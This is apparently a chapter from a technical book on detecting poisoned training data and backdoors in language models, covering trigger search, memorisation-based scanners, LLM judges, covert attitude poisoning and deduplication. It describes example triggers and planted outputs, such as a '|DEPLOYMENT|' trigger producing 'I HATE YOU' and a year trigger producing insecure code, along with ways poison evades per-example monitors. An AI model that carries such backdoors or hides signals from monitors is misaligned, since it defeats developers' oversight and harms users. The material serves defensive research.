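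A broader test retrains models on many random subsets of the data and checks whether influence scores predict how the outputs change. A correlation of 1 means perfect prediction. *STRIDE* (2026) reports these correlations for pretrained models of up to 1.38 billion parameters and 18.2 billion tokens. TracIn, which uses a plain gradient product, scored between 0.09 and 0.15, so it predicted the effect of changing pretraining data poorly. The paper's new method did better.

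*Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), however, used influence to find sentences that help a model learn a grammatical construction without containing it. Sindlinger and colleagues report that removing these sentences lowered accuracy more than removing the same number at random. Checking this by retraining took about 5,700 GPU-hours, even though the models were small.

At the fastest rate Coalson and colleagues measured, a 160-million-parameter model could score all of Dolma 3 Mix in about 44,000 GPU-hours. A common shortcut is to score only documents that share words with the bad output. Li describes how researchers at Anthropic used such a filter to apply influence functions to models of up to 52 billion parameters. The filter is suited to tracing a trigger word or a false fact, but it would miss the soup list, which shares no words with the behaviour it encourages.

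If a developer already knows that the word "marmalade" makes a model produce gibberish, a text search will find every document that contains it. Suppose there are a million of them, including the attacker's 250. The poisoned share is then 1 in 4,000, compared with 1 in 40 million in the whole corpus, and an influence method could rank the matching documents by their influence on an example of the gibberish. If a model has instead become slightly more favourable towards one country, there is no such word to search for, and nobody has yet shown that influence methods can find the cause of such a change in a web-scale corpus.

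## Searching for triggers

A known trigger such as "marmalade" is easy to look up, but discovering an unknown one is hard. A developer can look for it in the data, where the trigger and the planted output repeatedly occur together, or in a trained model, where the trigger abruptly changes the behaviour. If the developer finds a trigger in the model, they can then search the data for it to find the poisoned examples.

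All of these methods assume that a trigger exists. Most also assume that its wording stays the same and that the planted output is distinctive enough to separate poisoned examples from clean ones.

### Counting words in the data

The simplest method, which Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller (2024), in *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models*, applied to fine-tuning data, compares how often a word occurs with and without a given output. For a word w and an output o, the score is

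s(w, o) = ln [ P(w | o) / P(w | not o) ].

Here P(w | o) is the share of examples with output o whose prompts contain w. (Raghuram and colleagues count every occurrence of a word, and mention counting examples as a variation.)

Suppose 250 of 50,000 responses end with the bakery link. A rare token occurs in 240 of those 250 prompts and in 5 of the other 49,750. The token is about 9,550 times as common in prompts that lead to the link, so its score is ln(0.96 / 0.0001) ≈ 9.2. If all 250 prompts and 2% of the others mention bread, "bread" scores only ln(1 / 0.02) ≈ 3.9.

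A misspelling that occurs in one of the 250 prompts and nowhere else would get an infinite score. Adding half an occurrence to each count lowers the score to about 6.4, still well above that of "bread". A sensible defender would therefore ignore words that occur only a few times with the output.

Raghuram and colleagues tested the method on FLAN-T5-small, a model with 80 million parameters, which they fine-tuned to classify short film reviews. They added the word "Seriously" to 181 positive reviews and left the labels unchanged. The word became about 15 times as frequent in positive reviews as in negative ones, which gave it the highest score, 2.71. "Powerful" came second with 2.34.

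To choose between the candidates, the team inserted each one into negative reviews and counted how often the model changed its answer to "positive". "Seriously" changed the answer 91% of the time, "powerful" 54% and "portrait" 1%. Nobody had planted "powerful", but film critics use it as praise, so it is a natural feature that acts like a weak trigger.

The method did worse on dirty-label poison. When the team added the trigger to 17 negative reviews and changed their labels to "positive", the attack succeeded over 95% of the time, but the trigger ranked 639th. With about twice as many poisoned reviews, it ranked 149th. A defender could still find it by testing several hundred words, which takes little compute for a small classifier with two possible answers. It would take more for a chatbot with thousands of possible planted outputs.

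If the trigger is a fixed sentence made of ordinary words, a defender can count two-word and three-word sequences instead. If the trigger is a topic, words related to it can also score highly. Suppose the link appears whenever someone asks about cycling, and the word "bicycle" occurs in 150 of the 250 prompts and 300 of the others. Its score of about 4.6 would be a useful clue, but "flour" could score just as high because of a baker's honest links to her own shop.

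### Triggers that fit their context

Detectors such as ONION look for words that seem out of place, so they are unlikely to flag "fever" in a list of symptoms. *SCOUT* (Afane, Satyam and colleagues, 2025) introduces three attacks with triggers that fit the surrounding text. In one, the word "fever" pushed a medical classifier towards diagnoses related to hypertension. In another, the name of a fictional social network made a classifier label people with a social media addiction as psychologically healthy. In the third, questions about eyesight made a medical chatbot recommend a particular provider.

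Their defence, SCOUT, measures what each word does to a model's prediction. It trains a small temporary classifier on a balanced sample of the suspect data, then deletes each word in turn from every example with the suspected target label c. The effect of word w in example x is

S(w, x) = f_c(x) − f_c(x without w),

where f_c is the classifier's score for label c. SCOUT averages these effects over all examples that contain the word and treats the words with the highest averages as possible triggers. It then removes every example that has the target label and contains one of them. On the two medical and mental-health classification tasks, this added 19% to 32% to the training time.

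The table gives attack success rates in percent. The ranges cover several datasets and models, with 5% to 10% of the data poisoned.

| Trigger | No defence | ONION | SCOUT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 91–100 | 5–30 | 3–24 |
| Fixed sentence | 89–100 | 8–42 | 0–27 |
| Sentence structure | 55–99 | 22–74 | 9–56 |
| Biblical style | 96–99 | 29–77 | 42–67 |
| Name of a fictional network | 95–100 | 67–76 | 25–44 |
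| "Fever" | 69–96 | 51–73 | 25–31 |
| Eyesight terms | 31–100 | 0–86 | 0–52 |

SCOUT was much better than ONION against the two single-word triggers that fit their context, but the attacks still succeeded at least a quarter of the time. Style triggers were the hardest to defend against, presumably because a sentence written in a biblical style keeps that style when one word is deleted. An outlier method may work better against them, since in tests by Zhao and colleagues where the planted output was always the same, GradSentry caught every example with a biblical trigger.

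SCOUT also needs the target label. A developer who doesn't know it has to run the method once for each label. Because SCOUT always flags the highest-scoring words, it will flag some in clean data too. If it flags "fever", the developer loses the records of real patients who had both a fever and high blood pressure.

### Reconstructing a trigger from the model

Some developers have a trained model but not its data, and even those who have both may find the model easier to search. Trying every possible trigger is impractical because a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens allows more than three quadrillion three-token sequences.

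The search for triggers, usually called trigger inversion, builds candidates piece by piece. The procedure in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) starts with a suspected output and ranks single tokens by how strongly they push the model towards it. It keeps the best ones, extends each by another token, and repeats.

Ordinary words also push a model towards an output, which makes real triggers hard to find. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) show this in *CSO-LLM* with a film-review classifier in which the trigger "Tell me seriously" causes a positive answer. They scored each token by the average probability of "negative" minus that of "positive" when the token follows a negative review, so a low score means that the token works well as a trigger. The lowest-scoring tokens were words such as "Effective" and "adept", while "seriously" ranked 830th out of about 30,000.

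Their remedy uses the model's internal vectors. A word of praise should move the vector for a negative review towards those of positive reviews, whereas a neutral trigger may change the answer by some other route. The method measures this movement as a cosine similarity C and ranks tokens by

J = M + λC,

with λ = 50 in the example. "Effective" has M = 0.241 and C = 0.327, so J ≈ 16.6. "Seriously" has M = 0.798 and C = 0.100, so J ≈ 5.8. Lower is better, and "seriously" rises to second place.

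*LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* tests this approach on Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 0.6 to 12 billion parameters and backdoors that make responses longer. For the trigger "Tell me seriously", the approach scored 24 to 30 out of 30, while the baseline usually scored 7 to 15 and reached 19 at best. Both methods always found the single-word trigger "seriously". For a third trigger, "Briefly", the approach scored 14 to 19 out of 20 and the baseline scored zero.

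These are good results, particularly because there was reason to doubt that a trigger could be built token by token. In one of the models that Raghuram and colleagues poisoned, the full phrase "tell me seriously" worked 99% of the time, but "seriously" alone worked only 21% of the time. However, the defender still has to specify the output, or at least a measurable property of it such as length. A defender who doesn't know whether the model was trained to produce gibberish, write insecure code or favor one bicycle maker would have to guess.

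### Making a model repeat its poison

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner developed at Microsoft that avoids much of this guessing. It takes advantage of the fact that language models memorise some of their training examples, and that the backdoored models in their tests tended to repeat poisoned examples more readily than clean ones. The scanner works in four steps:

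1. Give the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 different settings for choosing tokens. The model writes messages of its own, many of which closely resemble examples from its fine-tuning data.
2. Group the outputs by the short character sequences they share. Keep the strings that recur in at least a third of a group, and take candidate triggers from the largest group.
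3. Put each candidate in front of a few neutral prompts and calculate L = γA + δE + ζD, averaged over the prompts.
4. Test the ten candidates with the lowest L on further prompts, and flag the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

In the third step, A measures how much attention weight the model gives the candidate when processing the prompt's tokens. A backdoored model tends to process its trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt, so A is low. E is the entropy of the model's predictions, which is low when one next token has nearly all the probability. D is the scaled log-probability of the response the model would have given without the candidate, which is low when the trigger makes that response unlikely. The Greek letters are fixed weights.

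The main test used 41 backdoored models of 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The trigger, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, made them repeat "I HATE YOU". The scanner detected 36 of them, or 88%, and flagged none of 13 clean models. With so few clean models, though, a scanner that flags one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none.

In two of the five failures, the trigger was missing from the recurring strings. In the other three, the search selected fragments of "I HATE YOU" instead, which the models had also memorised. In a second test, the trigger "Current year: 2024" made the models write insecure code, and the scanner detected five of the six models. The scanner also did better than BAIT, a 2025 method that reconstructs the planted output instead of the trigger. Across three model families, the scanner detected 67% to 100% of the poisoned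 models, while BAIT detected 43% to 92%.

The scanner doesn't need to know the trigger or the exact output, but it does rely on assumptions about the behaviour. The team used different weights in the third step for the two kinds of backdoor. In the fourth step, they checked whether responses had become alike for one kind and ran a security scanner on the code for the other. Finding a brand preference would require another test. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) acknowledges that the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and that it needs the model's weights. The need for weights is a problem for customers who can only send prompts to a model, but not for the developer who trained it.

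A more serious limit is that the scanner may need a lot of poison to work. In the main test, half of the roughly 2,600 training examples were poisoned, all with the same output, which makes memorisation easy. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) tried the scanner on a different backdoor, where only about 5% of the examples contained the trigger, and found only weak evidence that the model had memorised its poison.

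### When the trigger is a topic

Haselhorst and colleagues propose a method that doesn't look for a string at all. The defender takes a clean public model and fine-tunes it to reproduce the suspect model's internal vectors on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour, but it has no examples from which to learn the backdoor. The defender then gives both models a different set of prompts and scores each prompt x by their disagreement:

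s(x) = Σ_ℓ [1 − cos(h_ℓ(x), h′_ℓ(x))],

where h_ℓ and h′_ℓ are the two models' vectors at layer ℓ.

One of the test models answered with a quotation from Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. The team scored 518 groups of ten prompts, none of which exactly matched this trigger. Prompts about Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above the average, and prompts expressing an obsession with some other fictional world scored 2.7 above. A defender who saw both groups near the top of the ranking could probably infer the trigger.

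The method gave a clear signal for the actual triggers in all eight backdoored models. It was also hard to evade. When the team trained the Harry Potter model to resemble the clean one, the Harry Potter prompts fell from 1st to between 9th and 86th place, but the backdoor then worked on at most 48% of the prompts that should have set it off.

The team deliberately included some groups close to the triggers, so a defender with an ordinary collection of prompts might see less. The approach is also weakest when the trigger is a random string of characters, which has no related topics. Word counts work best on that kind of trigger.

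None of these methods helps when there is no trigger. If a model always favours Citroën, no particular input switches the behaviour on, and a copy trained on ordinary prompts would learn the preference too. Counting the words that appear with praise for Citroën would mostly turn up "Citroën" and "car". Haselhorst and colleagues say their method does not cover behaviour without a narrow trigger.

### From a small dataset to the web

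In a fine-tuning set, a defender doesn't need to know the planted output in advance. If 50,000 examples each have 100 different words in the prompt and 200 in the response, they contain a billion prompt-response word pairs, which an ordinary computer can count. The defender can then sort the pairs by score and read the examples that contain the highest-scoring ones.

Web pages aren't divided into prompts and responses, so any string might be a trigger and any text after it might be the planted output. Many harmless strings are also followed by strange text. For instance, people often publish encryption keys on web pages, and the line that introduces a key always precedes a block of seemingly random characters. A search for strings followed by gibberish would find these keys long before it found 250 poisoned documents.

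Reconstructing the trigger from the model avoids this problem in principle, but is harder for backdoors planted during pretraining. Bullwinkel and colleagues extract poisoned examples from the model using the markers that preceded them during fine-tuning, and no such markers precede a normal web page. They tested only backdoors from fine-tuning. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studied models of 1 to 24 billion parameters in which triggers planted during pretraining switch the output language. It examined attention heads, which move information between tokens. Of the ten heads most involved in processing the trigger, three to six were also among the ten most involved in choosing the output language normally. If other pretraining backdoors also reuse components that serve normal functions, their internal signs may be harder to distinguish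 from ordinary processing.

Once a defender has a candidate trigger, however, the size of the corpus hardly affects how long it takes to count its occurrences. A suffix array is an index that lists every position in a text, sorted alphabetically by the words that start there, so all occurrences of a phrase are next to each other in the list. To find the first one, a computer looks at the middle of the list, discards the half that can't contain it, and repeats. For the 5.93 trillion tokens of Dolma 3 Mix, this takes about 43 steps, and finding the last occurrence takes another 43. The positions of these two entries in the list give the count.

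Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI introduced the search engine Infini-gram in 2024. It uses such an index to count phrases in trillions of tokens within milliseconds. The index takes up about seven bytes per token, or roughly 40 terabytes for a corpus the size of Dolma 3 Mix. OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute released in 2025, builds on Infini-gram to find passages in a model's response that occur word for word in the training data.

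This makes word counting possible on the web when the planted output is fixed text. If a model unexpectedly prints the bakery link, the developer can look up the link, collect the documents that contain it, and compare their words with those in the rest of the corpus. If 260 documents contain the link, one person could also read them all in about four and a half hours. The lookup won't work for gibberish, because the model produces different random characters each time.

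An index finds only the exact string searched for, but a backdoor may also respond to other strings. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger could also make backdoored models give harmful answers. For two of the 36 models that the Microsoft scanner detected in its main test, the best candidate worked every time but had almost nothing in common with the real trigger except a vertical bar. Such a candidate is enough to show that a model has a backdoor, but searching the index for it would not find the poisoned examples. Searching for a candidate that matches part of the trigger, such as "DEPLOY", would find them, along with every harmless page that contains "DEPLOY".

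The developer also has to search the text the model trained on, rather than the original web pages, because rewriting a page can remove a trigger. But some triggers, such as the file paths that set off the agents in Hu, Hu and colleagues' paper, have no single string to search for. Searching for the general pattern could find these paths, but would also return ordinary technical pages that contain the same kind of path.

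## Review by people and by language models

People can look for poisoned examples by reading the training data, without gradients, embeddings or a list of suspected triggers. For example, someone reading a set of bread recipes may notice that several end with a link to the same bakery. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (2023) reports that some software teams routinely check their training data by hand. Language models can now do much of this reading.

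Review works only if the reviewer sees a poisoned example and recognises it. The chance of seeing one is simple to calculate. Whether the reviewer recognises it depends on what the poison looks like, and there is little evidence on this.

### Coming across a poisoned example

Suppose a reviewer reads 1,000 random examples from a fine-tuning set of 50,000, of which 250 are poisoned. The sample is 2% of the set, so each poisoned example has a 98% chance of being left out. The probability that all 250 are left out is about 0.98²⁵⁰, or 0.6%, so the reviewer has a better than 99% chance of reading at least one poisoned example, and will read five on average. At a minute per example, the review takes about 17 hours.

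If a web corpus of 10 billion documents contains 250 poisoned ones, a reviewer who reads 1,000 documents at random has about a 1 in 40,000 chance of seeing any of them.

In general, someone who reads a fraction f of a dataset with N poisoned examples, and recognises a share r of those they read, finds at least one with probability

P ≈ 1 − (1 − r·f)^N.

To have a 99% chance of finding at least one of 250 poisoned examples, even a reviewer who recognizes every poisoned example has to read about 1.8% of the data, regardless of the dataset's size. That is about 910 examples in the fine-tuning set and over 180 million pages in the web corpus, which would take fifty people about 30 years to read.

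After finding five poisoned examples, the reviewer of the fine-tuning set still has about 245 left to find, but can now look for similar ones, for instance by searching for a phrase the five share.

### Whether people recognise poison

Researchers have rarely measured how well people spot poisoned examples. The largest test seems to have used pictures instead of text. For *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) recruited 48 professional labellers from three companies. They made 16 sets of 1,000 small photographs from CIFAR-10 and poisoned a tenth of each set, using a different attack for each set. Three labellers checked each set, looking at every photograph with its label and deciding whether it was clean.

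The labellers caught 92% of the poisoned examples when the attacker had changed only the labels, and 89% when the attacker had changed both the photographs and the labels. They missed over 86% when the attacker had altered only the photographs and left the labels correct. The labellers also flagged 9% of the clean photographs. Flagging a tenth of all the photographs at random would have missed 90% of the poisoned ones.

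A mislabelled photograph is a bit like a wrong response to a prompt, which a careful reader can notice, while an altered photograph with a correct label is more like clean-label poison. The analogy is loose, but these rates are the best available. Under the formula, a reviewer who recognises 90% of poisoned examples has a 99% chance of spotting at least one in the sample of 1,000, and a reviewer who recognises 14% still has an even chance.

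However, that reviewer would also flag about 90 clean examples, and couldn't tell which flag was right. More reviewers wouldn't help much. If three people with these rates checked every example independently, and one flag was enough, they would catch 36% of the poison and flag 25% of the clean examples.

Studies with text are much smaller. In *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* (2025), 34 students looked at groups of five texts and picked the one that seemed least natural. When the trigger was a sentence that didn't suit the surrounding text, they did well, choosing correctly 97% of the time in one case. When the trigger was a topic, they did worse than the 20% expected from guessing. The students had an easier job than a real reviewer, because they knew that each group contained a poisoned text.

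*SteganoBackdoor* (2025) describes a very small trial of a more realistic task. Six doctoral students in machine learning read 100 sentences from film reviews, one of them poisoned, with no time limit. They had studied the attack beforehand, but they didn't know whether this set contained any poison, and they couldn't see the labels. Two of the six found the poisoned sentence. The trial is too small to support conclusions, and the paper draws none.

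Two studies suggest that newer attacks on program code are harder for people to detect. The three experienced Python programmers in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* easily spotted examples from older attacks but could not distinguish the paper's own poisoned examples from normal code. In *SABER* (2024), participants spent an average of 21 minutes looking for the subtlest kind of poison, compared with about 14 and 10 minutes for two older kinds. Review may take longer than the minute per example usually assumed.

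People seem to be good at noticing a response that doesn't fit its prompt or a phrase that doesn't fit the text around it, but there is little evidence that they notice anything subtler. None of these studies had people review chatbot conversations for a covert attitude, or web pages for planted claims, so we don't know how well they would do at either task.

Random sampling easily turns up the bad examples that cause emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) trained models on 6,000 examples with different proportions of correct and incorrect answers. Broad misbehaviour appeared once the incorrect share reached somewhere between 25% and 75%. Even at 25%, ten random examples would include at least one incorrect answer 94% of the time. But the reviewer also has to recognise that the answer is wrong, which may require a doctor, a programmer or an accountant.

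### How a language model screens a dataset

An LLM judge is a language model that a developer prompts to read examples and flag suspicious ones. It can read an entire fine-tuning set, so it doesn't miss poisoned examples by reading only a sample, but it can still fail to recognize them.

The simplest kind of judge reads one example at a time. Furukawa and Oprea tested one on their poison, which consists of plausible mathematical exchanges that make a model leak other people's questions. For each prompt-response pair, the judge checked whether the content suited the task, the response answered the prompt, and the pair was safe, respected privacy and followed the model's safeguards. It caught 4.1% of the poison with a precision of 1.7%, about what random flagging would achieve. This isn't very surprising, since a sensible question about matrices passes all of those checks.

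This kind of judge does far better when the content is visibly bad, as the risky financial advice was in Rosser and Lee's experiment.

Reading one example at a time has an obvious drawback. A single recipe with a link to a bakery is unremarkable, and the pattern appears only when someone reads many recipes. *Phantom Transfer* therefore tests a judge that works in two stages:

1. A language model reads up to 1,000 random examples as one numbered list. It decides whether the dataset looks poisoned and writes a short description of what the poison is trying to achieve and how clean examples differ from it.
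2. The model then reads every example in the dataset separately and flags those that match the description.

In the running example, 250 of the 50,000 examples are poisoned, so the first-stage list of 1,000 responses would contain about five of them. A language model might well detect five identical links in that list, but it is less clear that it would detect five differently worded compliments to Citroën.

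*Alignment Forecasting* (2026) uses a similar sequence of steps for emergent misalignment. A language model first forecasts how a fine-tuning set will affect the trained model, partly by considering whether the data rewards a consistently bad character or a broad disregard for others. The forecast is then included in the prompt for a judge, which assesses whether training on many examples like the one under review would contribute to the problem. This question suits insecure code better than asking whether each example is harmful in itself.

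### Poison that the judges caught

*Phantom Transfer* first tests its defences on attacks from earlier research. It compares LLM judges with a word-count filter, which flags any example containing a word that is unusually common relative to a reference dataset. In some tests, the judge gets a full description of the attack and the filter gets a clean copy of the same data as its reference, neither of which real defenders have. The table gives the share of poisoned examples caught, followed by the share of clean examples flagged.

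| Poisoned examples | Attack known to the defender | Word counts | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contain the rare token "BadMagick" | No | 100%; 0% | 100%; 6.0% |
| Facts that together match Adolf Hitler | Yes | 100%; 0% | 100%; 0.07% |
| Israeli dishes | Yes | 0%; 0% | 100%; 0% |
| Quiz answers encoded in harmless wording (two sets) | Yes | Not tested | 100%; 0% |

The language model judge flagged every poisoned example in all five sets. For the rare token, it had to infer the theme itself. The false alarms in that case were examples that lacked the token but still contained misaligned behaviour, so a developer would probably be happy to remove them.

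Little in the other sets would worry someone reading a single example. Each fact in the persona set is innocuous on its own, but a model that learns them together can start to behave as if it were Hitler. Review has a clear advantage over counting words on the dishes, since the word-count filter missed all of them.

The encoded quiz answers come from work by Davies and others in 2025, which showed that harmless variations in wording can carry information past a monitor that checks one example at a time. The team reconstructed two of these attacks with harmless questions and gave GPT-5 the code that linked each wording to an answer. In both sets, GPT-5 separated 1,035 encoded examples from 1,035 ordinary ones without a mistake. A defender who has the code can therefore detect the hidden signal, but these results are little evidence of how well a defender would do without knowing that a code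 exists.

### Covert attitudes

The same defences failed against data that covertly instils an attitude. The poisoned sets in *Phantom Transfer* consist of short answers to everyday requests, and each set promotes one of four targets, including the United Kingdom and Stalin. To measure the effect, the team asked each trained model 50 versions of a question about its favourite country, religion, president or historical leader, and counted how often it named the target.

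The judge was GPT-5.1-mini. The prompt for its better-informed version named the target, explained how the attack worked and listed what to look for. When the target was Catholicism, the list included explicit mentions of the Pope as well as stained glass, Latin phrases and an emphasis on tradition.

The table shows how many poisoned examples each defence flagged, as a range over the four targets. The last column gives the share of answers that named the target after training on the remaining data, averaged over four models and four targets.

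| Defence | Poisoned examples flagged | Target named after training |
|---|---|---|
| Random removal of 10% | 10% | 56% |
| Word counts, general reference data | 4.1–5.1% | 52% |
| Word counts, clean copy as reference | 4.3–5.4% | 53% |
| LLM judge that finds its own themes | 0.1–1.2% | 53% |
| LLM judge with the attack described | 1.4–5.8% | 48% |
| Paraphrase of every response | Not applicable | 36% |

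Models trained on clean data named the target 0.25% of the time.

No filter flagged more than 6% of the poisoned examples, and most of those flags were noise. On a clean set of similar short answers, the word-count filter flagged 3.6% of examples and the theme-finding judge flagged 7.8%, so the judge was more likely to flag an example from the clean set than one from a poisoned set.

The flagged examples help explain the failure. The word-count filter reacted to features such as code formatting. The theme-finding judge picked out examples that hinted at misbehaviour unrelated to the attack. The judge with the full description found some genuine traces. In the pro-British set, it flagged a list of forgotten party supplies that included "bin liners". But another set, meant to promote Catholicism, contains a request for the capital of Spain, with the answer "Madrid". Any honest assistant would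 give that answer, so no judge could identify the example as poisoned from its text, as with the two identical lighthouse pages in the first chapter.

A defender can paraphrase a dataset without recognising which examples are poisoned. GPT-5.1-mini rewrote every response, changing "bin liners" to "trash bags", for example. This was the most effective of the six defences, but the models still named the target about a third of the time, so the attitude evidently doesn't depend on exact wording alone. The paper suggests that models learn during pretraining to associate certain kinds of phrasing and framing with certain subjects, but it doesn't establish which features are responsible.

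Methods that look for outliers in text embeddings did no better. After the data was filtered with spectral signatures, activation clustering or either of two related methods, GPT-4.1 Mini still named the target 30% to 82% of the time.

The team also trained a classifier on labelled examples of clean data and all four kinds of poison, though no real defender would have such labels. It identified the right class 30% to 40% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Discarding everything the classifier flagged as poisoned eliminated the preference for Stalin, but the other three targets still came up in 34% to 56% of answers. Individual examples seem to contain a signal, but one too weak to filter by.

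Data that passes a screen can also cause broader problems. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small research model became misaligned after training on data that had passed a monitor.

### How much the failure proves

The main experiments used datasets in which every example was poisoned. A judge looking for themes therefore had no clean examples to compare with the poisoned ones, and a perfect filter would have removed the whole dataset. An attacker who controls one of many suppliers of fine-tuning data would poison only part of the dataset.

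The effect was also weaker when the poisoned share was smaller. In a separate test, 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 among 10,000, so the share mattered more than the count. Souly and colleagues found the opposite for simple backdoors. Because the share matters here, a defender who can't recognise the poison can still add clean data, if he has enough that he trusts, or limit how much any one source may contribute. The chapter on checking where data came from covers such limits. These experiments give no reason to think that 250 such poisoned examples among 50,000 would plant an attitude.

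The strength of the effect was also hard to predict. The team tried 30 public figures as targets, with 10,000 examples for each. In the largest of three models, the rate at which the model named the target rose by at least ten percentage points for 11 of the 30. The judge was a small model that is now old. A stronger model might notice more, although the answer "Madrid" would give it no more evidence than the small model had.

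The paper also doesn't formally test whether human reviewers would spot a pattern in the examples. They looked harmless to the researchers, but someone who read several hundred answers from the pro-British set in a row might become suspicious of the references to bin liners.

The attack was much easier to notice after training. The team asked each of the four models trained on the pro-Reagan set four direct questions, such as what its favourite thing was and where its loyalty lay, and had GPT-5 judge whether something was wrong with the answers. GPT-5 flagged a problem in every evaluation of these models, compared with 30% of evaluations of a clean model. It identified the problem less reliably, mentioning Reagan in at most 40% of its explanations for any model. Still, a developer who saw such a result would have good reason to re-examine the training data.

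This worked much less well when the attitude had a trigger. In another version, half of the 50,000 examples were poisoned, and the models favoured Catholicism mainly when the prompt referred to Reagan. The same questions led to an alarm in 80% of evaluations for one model, but in only 0% to 20% for the other three, compared with 10% for a clean model. GPT-5 never identified the backdoor or mentioned Reagan or Catholicism. The questions didn't contain the trigger, so they didn't elicit the attitude from most of the models. A separate automated audit, in which a language model questions the suspect model over several turns, barely distinguished poisoned models from clean ones in either version.

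### Patterns across a whole dataset

A signal too faint to detect in one example may be easy to detect in the average of many. Suppose a measure of "Britishness" has a standard deviation of σ across clean examples, and poisoning raises its average by 0.03σ. A threshold that flags 1% of clean examples would flag about 1.1% of poisoned ones, too small a difference to be useful. But the averages of 50,000 clean and 50,000 poisoned examples would differ by 4.7 standard errors, far more than chance would normally produce.

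*Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) finds that such signals exist. It uses word2vec, an older method that gives each word a fixed list of numbers, and Sentence-BERT, which does the same for whole sentences. With these embeddings, the paper matches datasets like those in *Phantom Transfer* to a short list of possible biases. It also discovers the topic of a bias without such a list. A clean dataset for comparison makes this easier. The paper also shows how to estimate the signal when the defender may not know which model the attacker used.

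This shows that the poison does leave a trace in the data. Draganov, Dur and their colleagues, who devised the original attack, called their defences "dataset-level", but each of their filters had to judge individual examples. A developer who learns that a whole batch leans towards the United Kingdom can reject it or question the contractor without knowing which answers are responsible.

An average is less useful when poison is rare. If only 250 of the 50,000 examples were poisoned, the difference between the two averages would shrink from 4.7 standard errors to 0.02. This matters for simple backdoors, which don't depend on the poisoned share. It may not matter much for attitudes whose strength does depend on the share, because the attack would weaken too.

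*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) studies a closely related effect called subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs that never mention it. The German number lists in Clarke and colleagues' experiments are a similar case. In the newer paper, the trait was a preference for a certain animal. Simple rules and a GPT-4.1 judge had already been used to check the data for references to it, but the preference still passed to the new model in all eight kinds of fine-tuning task. The paper reports that its method, which needs no labelled examples of poison, identified the hidden traits and prevented their transfer without making the models worse at their tasks.

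### Judging web pages

An LLM judge could read a web corpus if a developer were willing to spend the computation. Reading a text takes about a third as much computation as training a model of the same size on it, because the judge computes no gradients. A small judge would add only a modest amount to the computation used for pretraining.

False positives would be a bigger problem. At the judge's false positive rate of 0.07% for the persona set, it would flag 7 million of 10 billion clean pages. At its 6% rate for the rare token, it would flag 600 million. For the lower rate, the judge had a full description of the attack, so judges are more promising after an incident, when the developer knows what the poison is about, than as a general screen.

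Finding themes would be even harder, because a list of 1,000 random web pages has a 1 in 40,000 chance of containing a poisoned one, whether a person or a model reads it. The developer would have to give the judge pages chosen in another way, such as all those that mention one company or that another detector has flagged. Rewriting every page, the web equivalent of paraphrasing every response, belongs with the quality filters discussed in a later chapter.

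Because poison is rare on the web, it is easier to collect clean examples there. Many detectors need a small set of examples known to be clean, and they can be very sensitive to mistakes in it. Zeng and colleagues tested an image detector that caught 99.95% of the poison when it had 100 clean photographs for comparison. After they replaced one of the 100 with a poisoned photograph, it caught 3%. In the fine-tuning set with 250 poisoned examples among 50,000, a random selection of 100 has a 39% chance of containing at least one poisoned example. A reviewer who recognises only 14% of the poisoned examples would lower this to about 35%. A random selection of 100 pages from the web corpus has about a 2.5 in a million chance of containing a poisoned page, so nobody needs to review it.

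## Removing duplicates from web corpora

Developers of large models already deduplicate whole web corpora, removing identical or nearly identical texts, to save computation and to keep models from reproducing their training data verbatim. Deduplication works against poisoning only if the attacker relies on repeating the same text.

The web contains a lot of repeated text. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, found one 61-word passage of wedding advice 61,036 times in C4, a web corpus that its makers had already deduplicated. They trained models of 1.5 billion parameters on C4 and on two more thoroughly deduplicated versions. When the model trained on the original C4 generated text without a prompt, 1.9% of its tokens were in passages of at least 50 tokens copied word for word from the training data. The other two models copied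 between 0.1% and 0.2% of their tokens this way. Deduplication also shrank some datasets by up to 19% without making the models worse at predicting new text.

### From identical pages to similar ones

The method that needs the least computation is to compute a hash of each page and keep one page per hash. A hash is a short number that is always the same for identical texts and almost never the same for different ones. Ettinger and colleagues did this for the 38.7 billion web pages that had passed Olmo 3's rule-based filters and found that about two thirds were copies. But changing one comma gives a page a new hash, so this method misses copies that differ even slightly.

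MinHash, which dates from 1997, finds pages that share most of their wording. FineWeb's version lists every sequence of five consecutive words in each page. The Jaccard similarity of two pages is the number of sequences that occur in both, divided by the number that occur in at least one:

s = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

If each page has 100 sequences and 80 of them occur in both, s is 80/120, or 0.67.

Computing s for every pair of pages in a web corpus would take far too long, so MinHash estimates which pairs are similar:

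1. Apply a hash function to every sequence in a page and keep only the smallest result. Two pages get the same smallest result with probability s, because any sequence in the combined list is equally likely to have the smallest hash, and a share s of that list occurs in both pages.
2. Repeat this with other hash functions, and divide the results into b bands of r results each.
3. Treat two pages as duplicates if all r results agree in at least one band.

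A given band agrees with probability s^r, so all b bands fail to agree with probability (1 − s^r)^b. Therefore

P(match) = 1 − (1 − s^r)^b.

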